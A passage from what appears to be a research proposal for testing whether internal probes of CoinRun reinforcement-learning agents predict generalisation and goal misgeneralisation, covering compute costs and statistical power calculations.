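Each row uses more than one measurement because several results are ambiguous alone. A new head could help an agent that memorised its training levels succeed on new ones, if its encoder also contains the information needed there. The deletion test would distinguish this agent from one that merely chooses wrong actions. If the hazard probe is accurate but a new head still fails, the information may be in a form that the head cannot easily learn to use.

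### What the experiment would cost

The Procgen paper reports a speed of 200 million steps a day on one graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, the whole experiment would take about 1,525 GPU hours.

| Part | Runs | Steps per run | Total steps | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 35 | 256 million | 8.96 billion | 1,075 |
| New heads on trained encoders | 70 | 25 million | 1.75 billion | 210 |
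| Whole network retrained | 70 | 25 million | 1.75 billion | 210 |
| New heads on untrained encoders | 10 | 25 million | 0.25 billion | 30 |

That is about 64 days on one GPU or 8 days on eight. The estimate assumes 2019 hardware, so newer processors should be faster. Training the extra agents that supply images would add a little time, and the probes would take almost none by comparison.

### How strong a correlation would have to be

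The researchers could also test whether any measure predicts an agent's score on new levels. Six candidates are the accuracy for hazards, the accuracy for the coin, the extra level information, the effective rank, and two properties from the maze study, complexity reduction and orthogonality. For n agents, the smallest statistically significant correlation is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t comes from a standard statistical table. With 35 agents and the usual 5 per cent threshold, t is 2.03 and r is about 0.33. But if the researchers test six unrelated measures, the probability that at least one passes by luck is about 26 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent threshold by six corrects for this. It raises t to 2.81 and r to about 0.44.

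Even a much higher correlation could be misleading, because the number of training levels affects both probe accuracy and score. Suppose that agents trained on 100 levels average 6.7 points on new levels and 70 per cent accuracy on the hazard probe, while agents trained on 16,000 levels average 9.8 points and 95 per cent. Across both groups, accuracy and score would be strongly correlated. Yet among agents trained on the same number of levels, those with more accurate probes might score no higher.

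The researchers therefore need to check correlations within each training-set size. Five agents per size are too few to test each size separately, because a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. They could instead subtract each size's average from both variables and combine all 35 agents, which would lower the threshold to about 0.37 if they test one measure, or 0.48 if they test six.

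If the true correlation within each training-set size were 0.5, the experiment would detect it about 80 per cent of the time when testing one measure, but less often when testing six. Agents trained on 16,000 levels will probably all score close to 98 per cent, so most of the evidence would come from the smaller training sets. Training more agents on 500 levels, with different amounts of regularisation, would give more variation to explain and take about 31 GPU hours per agent.

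To test whether measurements can warn of a failure, the researchers should use them to predict which agents will run past a moved coin before testing any agent on such levels. All 35 agents may run past it, because all were trained with the coin at the wall, and there would then be no differences to predict. The researchers should therefore also train a few agents with the coin moved in up to 2 per cent of levels, as their behaviour should vary more. Predictions from the measurements would have to be more accurate than predictions based only on each agent's training history. If they were not, and no measure predicted scores among agents with training sets of the same size, the sceptic would be right that behavioural tests are enough for CoinRun.
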